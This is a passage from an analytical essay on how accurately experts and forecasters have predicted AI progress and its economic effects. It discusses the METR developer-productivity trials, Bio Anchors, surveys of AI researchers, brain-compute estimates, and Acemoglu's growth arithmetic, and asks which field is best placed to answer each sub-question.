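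Another group forecast FrontierMath, a mathematics test, more accurately than most of LEAP's experts. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people in the winter of 2024 to 2025, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as fairly junior. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They may have done better than most of LEAP's experts, despite being junior, because they expected the recent trend to continue.

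Todd gave a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Todd attributes the mistake to expecting a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries. That gap turned out to be small in mathematics, but in programming, good test scores were a much poorer guide to how useful the tools were at work.

### Programmers, economists and a wrong sign

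Experts made the opposite mistake in a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large public software projects. The programmers listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. For each of the 246 tasks, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools. The tasks took about two hours on average, and the programmers recorded how long they spent.

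Before the tasks began, the programmers predicted how much AI would help. The researchers also described the trial in detail to two groups of outside experts and asked them to predict its result. The machine learning experts came from leading AI companies and universities, and the economists were mainly academics and doctoral students. The table shows each prediction as the time a job would take with AI if it took an hour without it.

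| Who | Change in time with AI | Minutes for a one-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 37 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 37 |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% shorter | 46 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 48 |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 71 |

The outside experts had a reason to think carefully, because the researchers offered money for accuracy. Each expert guessed a ratio, the time needed without AI divided by the time needed with it, and could earn

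payment = $50 × (1 − (true ratio − guessed ratio)²)

with a minimum of zero. A forecast of 39 percent shorter is a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.61 = 1.64, and the true ratio was 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84. The difference is 0.80, so an expert who gave the economists' typical answer would have earned about $18. Someone who guessed that AI would make no difference would have earned nearly $49.

The two professions' matching forecasts may not be strong evidence, because economists, who study productivity, and machine learning researchers, who study the tools, may have relied on the same studies. Earlier experiments on artificial programming tasks had found gains of 21 to 65 percent, and studies in real workplaces had found gains of 14 to 51 percent on measures such as lines of code. Both forecasts fall well within those ranges. In the trial, by contrast, the programmers already knew their projects very well, and the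 projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

The programmers, who knew the work best, made the closest forecasts, but they were still wrong about whether AI would help or hurt. More worryingly, after months of using the tools, they still believed that AI had saved them time. A specialist's account of how much AI helps with their own job is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, at least when nobody has timed the work.

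METR began a second trial in August 2025 to update the result. It included 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI shortened the work by 18 percent for the returning programmers and by 4 percent for the new ones. Both estimates were compatible with no effect, since the uncertainty ranges were 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer for the returning programmers and 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer for the new ones.

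METR regards these numbers as unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. People who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The missing programmers and tasks were probably those that gained most from AI, so the true time saved was probably larger than METR measured.

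METR thinks AI was probably helping these programmers more by early 2026, so a forecast that seemed badly wrong in mid-2025 may have been wrong partly because it was early. Still, an 18 percent time saving, if that estimate is right, is only about half what the experts had expected from much weaker tools.

### Risk, revenue and public concern

Some of the AI Digest's questions were about AI's effects outside the laboratory. The table compares the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

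| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
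| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These enthusiasts expected very fast progress and forecast test scores fairly well, but they still underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from starting with an out-of-date figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Many of them also assumed that revenue would at most triple in a year, which would have given only $19 billion even from the correct figure, but it grew nearly fivefold.

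They made the opposite error about public concern, forecasting more than three times the actual level. Some had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to draw the public's attention.

They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The company raised it. Many respondents had argued that models would not give novices much practical help in making such weapons. Epoch AI compares this mistake to a 2025 study in which biology experts and superforecasters both drastically underestimated how much models could help. The biologists understood the laboratory work, but judging how much of it a model can explain to a novice also takes knowledge of the latest models, which may change several times a year.

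### The latest forecasts

LEAP's newer forecasts could be checked unusually soon. METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI system can do, counted as the time a skilled person would need. One version of this measure requires the system to succeed 80 percent of the time, and in April 2026 the record on it was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists what the record would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. By 8 May an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd had predicted six hours for the end of the year, and in late October he still thought this was about right.

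Even people who follow AI closely have had trouble keeping up with its progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) records forecasts that the blog published in mid-January. By early March, its forecast for a measure based on a 50 percent success rate already looked clearly too low.

AI revenue again grew faster than forecast. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most of the panel also underestimated AI use at work. They expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 percent.

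The superforecasters did better on a question about forecasting itself. ForecastBench compares AI systems with people on forecasting questions, using a standard that superforecasters set in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI improved faster than all three forecasts implied. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the benchmark by July 2026.

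Superforecasters had also warned that such a result might mean little. Many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport and share prices, where access to data helps more than judgment. New systems are also tested every two weeks, so one may pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this argument, but a contest on Metaculus provides a second measurement. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a difference well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. The superforecasters who expected AI to catch up soonest were right that the gap would close, but they expected it to happen later than it did.

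Todd scored various groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, what company leaders promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd has a stake in the conclusion because he argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. But he also lists his own misses, including several forecasts of much slower progress than occurred.

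### How much the record can show

The four AI results in the XPT seem at first to favour the experts overwhelmingly. Using Goldman's method, a reader who starts out undecided can multiply the four probabilities for each group:

experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 = 0.0020

superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.000031

The results were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts, which would leave the reader about 98 percent sure that the experts had the better view of AI progress. But the calculation treats the results as independent. The same advances in language models raised all four scores, so a forecaster who underestimated those advances was bound to miss on every question. If the four results count as one surprise, the ratio is closer to the single-question average of just under 3, and the reader should be only about 74 percent sure. The same caution applies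 to the 2026 results in mathematics, which look like many separate successes but come from the same few models.

Everyone who guessed high, for whatever reason, will also look good over a short period in which AI moved faster than its earlier trend. The XPT's climate experts guessed high too, about a technology that then stalled. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, and he placed his forecasts about halfway between the two trends. That was sensible given the evidence at the time, although the forecasts scored badly.

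Groups also learn, so correcting for their old errors can mislead. In 2022 superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about AI progress. By the spring of 2026 their median date for AI that succeeds at eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time was 2028, two years before the experts' date. Someone who still adjusted every superforecaster's estimate upwards because of 2022 might be correcting an error the group had already fixed. A good record can also go out of date. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts about right overall. Eight years after that survey, the same profession's typical forecast for a major mathematical discovery was 28 years too late.

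The accuracy of people's forecasts of AI test scores hasn't shown whose long-range view is right. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 forecast higher test scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. One reason is that a sceptic can expect test scores to rise fast but think they matter less. Epoch AI cites two well-known forecasters whose predictions for human-level AI differ by decades, mainly because they disagree about how much the tests mean.

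Forecasters who expect too little of AI's abilities sometimes expect too much of the economy. An Open Philanthropy analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. METR's trial shows a similar gap, since programmers worked more slowly with AI despite its strong test results. The main exception is AI companies' revenue, which forecasters have repeatedly set too low. Revenue is closer to economic value than a test score is, because it measures what customers will pay. Even so, $100 billion a year in revenue equals about 0.3 percent of US output.

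So far, no group has been much more accurate than the others in forecasting AI's effect on economic growth. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026, and there has been none. Economists, engineers and superforecasters mostly agreed on this, so the result doesn't help a reader decide which of them to believe about 2040.

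## Who should be heard on whether and when AI can do the work?

Without a decisive track record to go by, a forecaster can still ask who has evidence on each part of the question. Whether AI will be able to do a kind of work cheaply and reliably depends on how fast computing power and training methods improve, how much computing power is enough for the work, which abilities today's systems lack, and what the work involves. Some people argue that machines could never do the work.

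### Computing power, methods and cost

Machine learning and hardware engineers have the best measurements. They know what a chip can do per dollar and what it costs to train and run a model. They also have scaling laws, which relate a model's errors to the amount of data and computing used to train it. Sarma and colleagues think these inputs have real predictive value, because chip trends follow from the economics of hardware and investors are risking their own money. Engineers can therefore say a good deal about next year's models, especially if they work at a leading company and have seen unreleased models. Forecasting a date for human-level AI also requires estimating how much computing such a system needs and how quickly researchers will find more efficient methods.

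In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, combined all of these in a forecast known as Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated the computing needed to train human-level AI in several ways. One estimate started from the human brain, and the highest counted the computation in every animal brain in evolutionary history, about 10^45 operations. Cotra then worked out when companies could afford that much computing, which gave a forecast centred on the 2050s.

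By early 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander thought Cotra's forecast was about 20 years too late, and he looked for the cause in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Cotra had forecast companies' spending and chip prices quite well, but had assumed that better methods would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200 percent. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When John Crox put the observed rates into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

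The 30 percent came mostly from one study of how the computing power needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell from year to year. Later research found that the apparent speed of such gains varies about tenfold, and that it is much faster on hard problems than on easy ones where people have already made the obvious improvements. Cotra had warned that this part of the forecast had the least research behind it. The biological part mattered much less, and Alexander reports that keeping only the guess based on the human brain would barely change the result. A forecaster with time to consult one specialist about Bio Anchors should have chosen someone who studied training methods rather than the brain.

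According to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, however, estimating how much computing human-level AI needs is the hard part. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo praised Cotra's model but replaced those estimates with his own. Nobody can check such estimates until human-level AI exists, so Cotra's good forecasts of spending and prices don't show that her estimates of computing needs were right.

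### Why researchers' dates are weak

People who want to know when AI will be able to do the work usually ask AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, the third survey in a series that began in 2016. In it, 1,714 people estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

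| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had the same contradiction, with gaps of more than 60 years.

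The occupations question told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, although Sarma and colleagues describe it as being about economic deployment as well as capability. Their reading would make the gap reasonable. Grace and colleagues suggest two other explanations, though nobody knows which explanation is right. Some people may have thought about adoption anyway, and those asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one first, which may have made them more cautious.

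Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. Half of the respondents gave the probability that machines could do every task within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. The typical date for a 50 percent chance was 34 years away in the first group and 17 years away in the second, although both groups were asked about the same machines.

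The forecast dates also change suddenly. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for when AI could do every task moved only from 2061 to 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047. Respondents also forecast 39 specific achievements, expecting AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to solve a problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems in 27, which was about as wrong as the forecast that AI researchers gave a year later.

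Technical knowledge may have little effect on when people expect AI to be able to do the work. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked several groups in 2012 and 2013 when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could do most professions as well as a typical person. The median was 2050 among 29 of the most-cited AI researchers and 2048 among 43 people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of the attendees did no technical work, and they often doubted claims that progress would be easy. The groups were small, but the medians would probably have differed more if building AI systems gave people special insight into timing.

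Researchers' judgments are more reliable on questions about methods. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports on a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of the 475 respondents, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities, where few people train the largest models.

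This result doesn't conflict with a date of 2047 or even 2030, because AI companies change their methods as they scale. Around 2024, for example, they found that models could handle much longer tasks when they used more computing power on each answer. A respondent could have thought scaling alone would fail but expected new methods to succeed within a few years. The survey supports a wider range of dates in forecasts that rely only on growth in computing power, but it gives little reason to choose a later date. It also predates the advances of 2026.

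### How much computing is enough

Neuroscientists study the brain, the only system that can already do all human work. The most thorough attempt to use their knowledge in an AI forecast is Carlsmith's (2020) *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, whose estimate Erdil and Besiroglu used to price an AI worker. It measures computing power in FLOP/s, the number of simple arithmetic operations, such as an addition or multiplication, that a computer can do in a second.

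The method to which Carlsmith gave most weight adds up what it would take to imitate the signals between brain cells. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections through which cells signal to one another, and each carries roughly 0.1 to 1 signals a second:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals a second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second

Imitating the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 operations, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Working out when each of the brain's 10^11 nerve cells fires, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per cell, gives the same range. Carlsmith thought learning would probably fit within it too, and that the brain's other kinds of signalling were too slow, too imprecise or too rare to add much.

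Another method scales up from a part of the brain that computers can roughly imitate. One such part is the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. An old estimate of 10^9 calculations a second for the retina implies 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain, while recent neural network models of the retina imply 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith gave these figures less weight, partly because the retina is more specialized than the rest of the brain.

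A third method sets an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each operation in an equivalent computer corresponded to at least one erased bit, that computer would need no more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith also briefly considered estimating the brain's capacity from how much information its parts exchange.

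Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain at any task, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s was less than 10 percent. In 2020, a $10,000 graphics chip could perform about 10^14 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith followed Ballantyne's advice to involve experts when working outside one's own field. The report names 25 outside experts in neuroscience who talked to Carlsmith, including Eve Marder and Konrad Kording, and eight in other fields. Six more neuroscientists commented on a draft. The experts disagreed with one another, and Carlsmith warned that those willing to talk may have leaned towards low estimates. Open Philanthropy had also become interested in the question through arguments from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers. Carlsmith's range is wide enough to allow for some bias, but the single figure of 10^15 is much less secure.

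Even a perfect estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain would leave most of the feasibility question open. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his work, Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge by studying an existing one. Counting its bricks could show that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer, and having the bricks doesn't provide a design. Similarly, Carlsmith's figure assumes that someone has already created the right software, which might be very hard. Creating it also takes far more computing than running it. One image-recognition network used about 10^10 operations to classify a picture, while training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many.

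A neuroscientist who shows that language models work nothing like brains hasn't shown that they can't do a paralegal's job. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 48 percent of respondents expected cognitive science to be among the largest contributors to human-level AI, and 42 percent said the same of algorithms revealed by neuroscience. Fewer chose artificial neural networks (40 percent) or large datasets (36 percent), yet today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from very large datasets. Experts on minds and brains can describe how people produce the abilities a job requires, but they have no special knowledge of other ways to produce them.

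### Missing abilities and an alleged proof

Cognitive scientists can also help identify abilities that work requires but AI tests may leave out. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that most AI benchmarks cover abilities that AI has already mastered. They say these benchmarks hardly measure several abilities that are hard to infer from behaviour alone, including knowing how reliable one's own judgment is, remembering particular events, learning throughout life, and understanding other people. The cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026) likewise argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* that intelligence involves far more than language.

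Suppose an AI system scores 95 percent on an accounting exam. Someone who expects it to replace accountants should ask whether it can retain what a client explained two months earlier and detect when a task is beyond its ability. Cognitive scientists know how to test for these abilities. But an ability that nobody has measured may still be present, and one that is missing this year may be present next year. People who train models should judge whether researchers can add a missing ability, and accountants should judge whether their work requires it.

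Some cognitive scientists go much further and argue that machine learning can't produce human-like AI. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claim to have proved this formally. They argue that the problem is intractable, meaning that the time and data needed grow so fast with its size that no realistic amount would be enough. If so, any AI that companies build in the near future would be at best a "decoy" that looks like a mind but lacks a mind's range. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, some of the same researchers write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI.

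Their proof imagines an engineer who can draw on examples of situations and of what people did in them. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than a set length, that meets this condition:

P(program's response is suitable) ≥ (number of suitable responses ÷ number of possible responses) + a small margin

If two of ten possible responses are suitable, a random guess succeeds 20 percent of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a method that could always find such a program could also solve a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. That problem is to work out, from samples of an unknown source, whether a short program could predict them perfectly or whether no short program could do noticeably better than guessing. They conclude that no such method exists.

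Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof needs the method to work on examples from almost any source, not only on human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, make legal moves. Computer scientists have known for decades that no method can learn every pattern, since a source could scramble its output with a code that nobody can reverse, but that doesn't show that human behaviour is unlearnable. The same reasoning would imply that computers can't learn to sort photographs into categories or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones, and they can do both.

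Guerzhoy doubts one possible defence, that human behaviour contains unlearnable patterns because people can follow any instructions, including instructions for scrambling a message. People have limited memories and usually write down the steps, which a machine could learn from. Someone has probably already written computer programs for the most complicated procedures that people carry out.

Guerzhoy's objection to the proof succeeds, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim to show that machine learning can produce human-like AI. Theoretical computer scientists are best placed to judge this dispute because it is about what a theorem covers. Even a sound version of the proof would have limited weight in an economic forecast, because it would concern how hard it is to match people across an unlimited range of situations, and a company doesn't need AI that can do that to process its invoices.

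### Understanding, consciousness and runaway progress

Philosophers have made the most famous arguments against thinking machines, but many of these have no bearing on what machines can produce. John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese. The answers are perfect, but the person doesn't understand them, and Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. His story assumes perfect answers, so it can't show that a machine would give bad ones or do a translator's job badly.

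An argument about understanding does bear on what AI can do if it comes with a prediction, for example that a system without understanding will fail on unfamiliar cases. Engineers can then test the prediction, and the philosopher has no special authority over the result. Consciousness could matter more directly where customers want a person, since some people will prefer a human priest or counsellor however good the AI becomes. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to set aside work of this kind, such as serving on a jury. How much of it there is depends on customer demand.

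Philosophers and historians are more useful for finding assumptions that nobody has defended. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree much more about history and technological change than about the technology itself. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a general law of accelerating progress, and he later predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Later writers extrapolated from computer chips instead of coal. Fisher and Severini are right that trends in chips don't establish a law of history. But they understate the technical side of the dispute. The difference between 30 and 200 percent annual gains in training efficiency moved one forecast by more than a decade, and studying views of history could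 not have revealed that.

The philosopher David Thorstad examines one such assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that AI able to improve itself would set off an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement makes the next one easier, and would soon be far more intelligent than any human. Thorstad objects that such an explosion requires sustained rapid growth, and that good ideas usually become harder to find. For example, doubling the number of components on a computer chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress may also run into bottlenecks, such as waiting for new chip factories, and eventually physical limits.

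Defenders of the hypothesis, such as the researcher Tom Davidson, reply that harder ideas needn't slow progress if the number of AI researchers grows fast enough. Suppose that each doubling of total research effort makes AI software *r* times twice as efficient, that is, gives *r* doublings of efficiency. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. The time for each doubling of efficiency is then

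time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes about 8.5 and the one after that 6, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, they take 24 and 48 months, and progress slows down. Ideas become harder to find in both cases. Thorstad's evidence about chips therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, but its defenders still have to show that r is above 1 and that a shortage of chips or experiments wouldn't delay the research.

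Philosophers can show that the argument depends on this number, but measuring it takes data from AI companies and methods from the economics of innovation. The number matters more for what happens after human-level AI than for whether it arrives. When Davidson added self-improvement to Cotra's model, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043, a smaller change than correcting the growth rates produced. Eminent technical researchers haven't been more confident in an explosion. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of matching them. The median was 90 percent among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and 50 percent among the most-cited researchers.

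### What the job requires

A survey question about "every task" leaves out a lot of detail. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, defined human-level AI as machines that do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. It took the tasks from O*NET, a US database that describes what people do in each occupation. To answer properly, researchers would have had to judge thousands of tasks from jobs they had never done.

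People who do those jobs can say what the descriptions leave out. Grace and colleagues asked about the electrical wiring of a new house, where an electrician can usually work before the walls are closed. Electricians also work in old houses, where they have to find out what earlier owners did behind the plaster, so a robot that could wire a new house might manage only part of the trade. Specialists know which mistakes are serious, too. A nurse can explain why a system that gets 99 percent of doses right, which looks excellent on a benchmark, may be unusable on a ward.

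AI researchers have doubts about their tests. In the AAAI (2025) survey, 75 percent of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI was holding back research, and 40 percent chose the lack of suitable methods as the biggest difficulty. The survey report adds that benchmarks do not adequately reflect how people would use a system in practice. Specialists in the work can help by setting realistic tasks and marking the results.

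Experts in a field have no special authority when they predict whether AI will pass a test of their work. Knowing why a job is hard for people is a poor guide to what will be hard for machines, as mathematicians learned in 2026. Biologists similarly underestimated how much models could help novices in the laboratory. AI researchers made the same mistake about their own work. When Grace and colleagues asked them which occupations would be among the last that machines could take over, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics.

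A forecaster who wants to know whether AI will be able to do a paralegal's work by 2032 could ask paralegals for a set of real cases and the errors they couldn't tolerate, then ask engineers how well current systems handle those cases and how fast the results are improving. Neither group should supply the date alone. Extending the measured trend gives a first estimate, which an experienced forecaster can then widen into a range to allow for surprises.

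| Sub-question | Best-placed field | Typical overreach |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will computing power, training methods and costs improve? | Machine learning and hardware engineers | Turning a trend in computing power into a date for all human work |
| How much computing would be enough to match the brain? | Neuroscientists, with computer engineers | Treating the estimate as a minimum, or as proof that AI is near or far |
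| Which abilities do tests leave out? | Cognitive scientists | Concluding that machines will never have them |
| Does a proof that human-like AI is impossible hold? | Theoretical computer scientists | Applying a result about all possible patterns to human behaviour |
| Does a general argument about machine minds bear on output? | Philosophers | Inferring poor work from a lack of understanding or consciousness |
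| Will AI research speed itself up? | Machine learning researchers, with economists who study innovation | Assuming that gains will continue without limit, or that harder ideas must end them |
| What does the job require? | People who do the job | Assuming that what is hard for people will stay hard for AI |
| When will AI be able to do the work? | No single field; measured trends and practised forecasters | Quoting a survey's median date as if it were a measurement |

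## Who should be heard on what capable AI would do to economic growth?

AI that can do a job makes the job cheaper and frees people to do something else. How much total output rises depends on the job's share of all costs, how many of those people find other work, and how much of that other work AI still can't do. Economists have methods for all of this, but some of the numbers they use fall within the expertise of other fields.

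### Acemoglu's four numbers

The lowest of the well-known forecasts, 0.07 points a year, comes from one multiplication in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which first circulated as a working paper in 2024. Acemoglu relies on Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978. When a task becomes slightly cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by the saving multiplied by the task's share of total costs. If packing parcels makes up 1 percent of costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.1 percent. Adding up the tasks that AI might make cheaper within ten years gives

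0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

or about 0.7 percent more TFP after a decade.

| Input | Value | Where the number comes from | Who is equipped to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 19.9% | A 2023 assessment of what language models could help with | Machine learning engineers, with people who do the jobs |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | A 2024 study of the cost of computer vision | Engineers for the cost of AI, economists for the wages it would replace |
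| Saving in labour costs | 27% | Early trials with call-centre staff and people doing writing tasks | Economists who run workplace trials |
| Labour's share of costs in exposed work | 57% | Economic statistics | Economists |

The exposure figure is a judgment about what AI can do, and Acemoglu keeps it at its 2023 value for ten years. The calculation therefore leaves out any new kind of work that AI has learned since then or will learn by the early 2030s. Raising that one number to 60 percent, while accepting all of Acemoglu's economics, triples the result to 2.1 percent. If, in addition, 60 percent of the exposed tasks are worth automating, at a saving of 50 percent, the result is 10 percent, or about one percentage point a year.

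Acemoglu argues for a low estimate. As AI Frontiers summarises his argument, AI easily learns tasks where success is clear and the steps are simple, such as transcribing audio. When success depends on context and is hard to check, as in finding the cause of a patient's cough, AI can only imitate what people usually do. Acemoglu accounts for such tasks by lowering his estimate of the ten-year gain to 0.53 percent. Korinek instead treats difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI able to do harder tasks as it gets more computing power.

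Both men are economists, but they disagree about machine learning. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 don't settle the disagreement. A computer can check a proof, so proving theorems is easy in Acemoglu's sense, however hard people find it. Evidence from nursing or teaching would be more useful.

Several other low forecasts use the same inputs, so they don't confirm Acemoglu's independently. According to Cunningham, the IMF economists who forecast 0.2 points a year for Europe also used 19.9, 23 and 27 percent. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, which forecast 0.15 points a year for the United States, reused the 23 percent. If the 23 percent is too low, all three forecasts are too low. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), a study of individual firms, reports that economists have rarely measured how quickly the gains shrink from one task or firm to the next.

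Newer measurements change the answer a great deal. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short tasks from their professions, with or without one of 13 language models. Those with AI earned 81 percent more per minute, and each year of progress in the models cut the time for a task by a further 8 percent. Merali projected that trend to the middle of the coming decade and got a productivity gain of 175 percent on exposed tasks. Merali also dropped the 23 percent, because running AI costs little compared with professional wages:

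0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 = 0.20

Merali's result of 20 percent over ten years is 28 times Acemoglu's. However, Acemoglu's formula takes a cost saving, and Merali entered a productivity gain of 175 percent. Someone who gets 175 percent more done costs 64 percent less per task, and with that saving the formula gives about 7 percent. That is still ten times Acemoglu's figure, and it uses the 2023 exposure estimate, which Merali left unchanged.

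The trial also showed why better models alone may not raise output much. The best models working without people earned grades above 6 out of 7 on analysis and writing tasks. People using those models scored about 4.3, the same as people using much weaker ones, because they made good drafts worse. On tasks that involved several steps with other software, the gain from AI was small enough to be due to chance, although participants had only a basic chatbot. How much firms gain therefore depends partly on whether they let AI work alone, a management decision that can't be predicted from AI tests.

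### When some tasks stay slow

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small cost savings. Large savings change each task's share of costs. Once packing parcels costs almost nothing, it no longer makes up 1 percent of costs, and further savings on it add almost nothing to output. Output then depends on the tasks that remain slow and on how easily firms can substitute the cheap tasks for the others.

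Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 0.5 and one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the rest, firms use only about 5 percent more of it relative to the rest. Tasks with an elasticity below 1 are complements, which means that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. For an elasticity of 0.5, the formula for total output is simple:

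total output = 1 ÷ (0.3 ÷ *a* + 0.7 ÷ *b*)

Here *a* is the output of the 30 percent of tasks that AI takes over, counted by their cost, and *b* is the output of the other 70 percent. Both are 1 today, and so is the total. If AI makes *a* free and unlimited, the term 0.3 ÷ *a* falls to zero and the total becomes 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43, a rise of 43 percent. Similarly, if the three-hour flight in a ten-hour journey became instantaneous, the journey would still take seven hours, and a traveller could make 1.43 times as many journeys in the same time.

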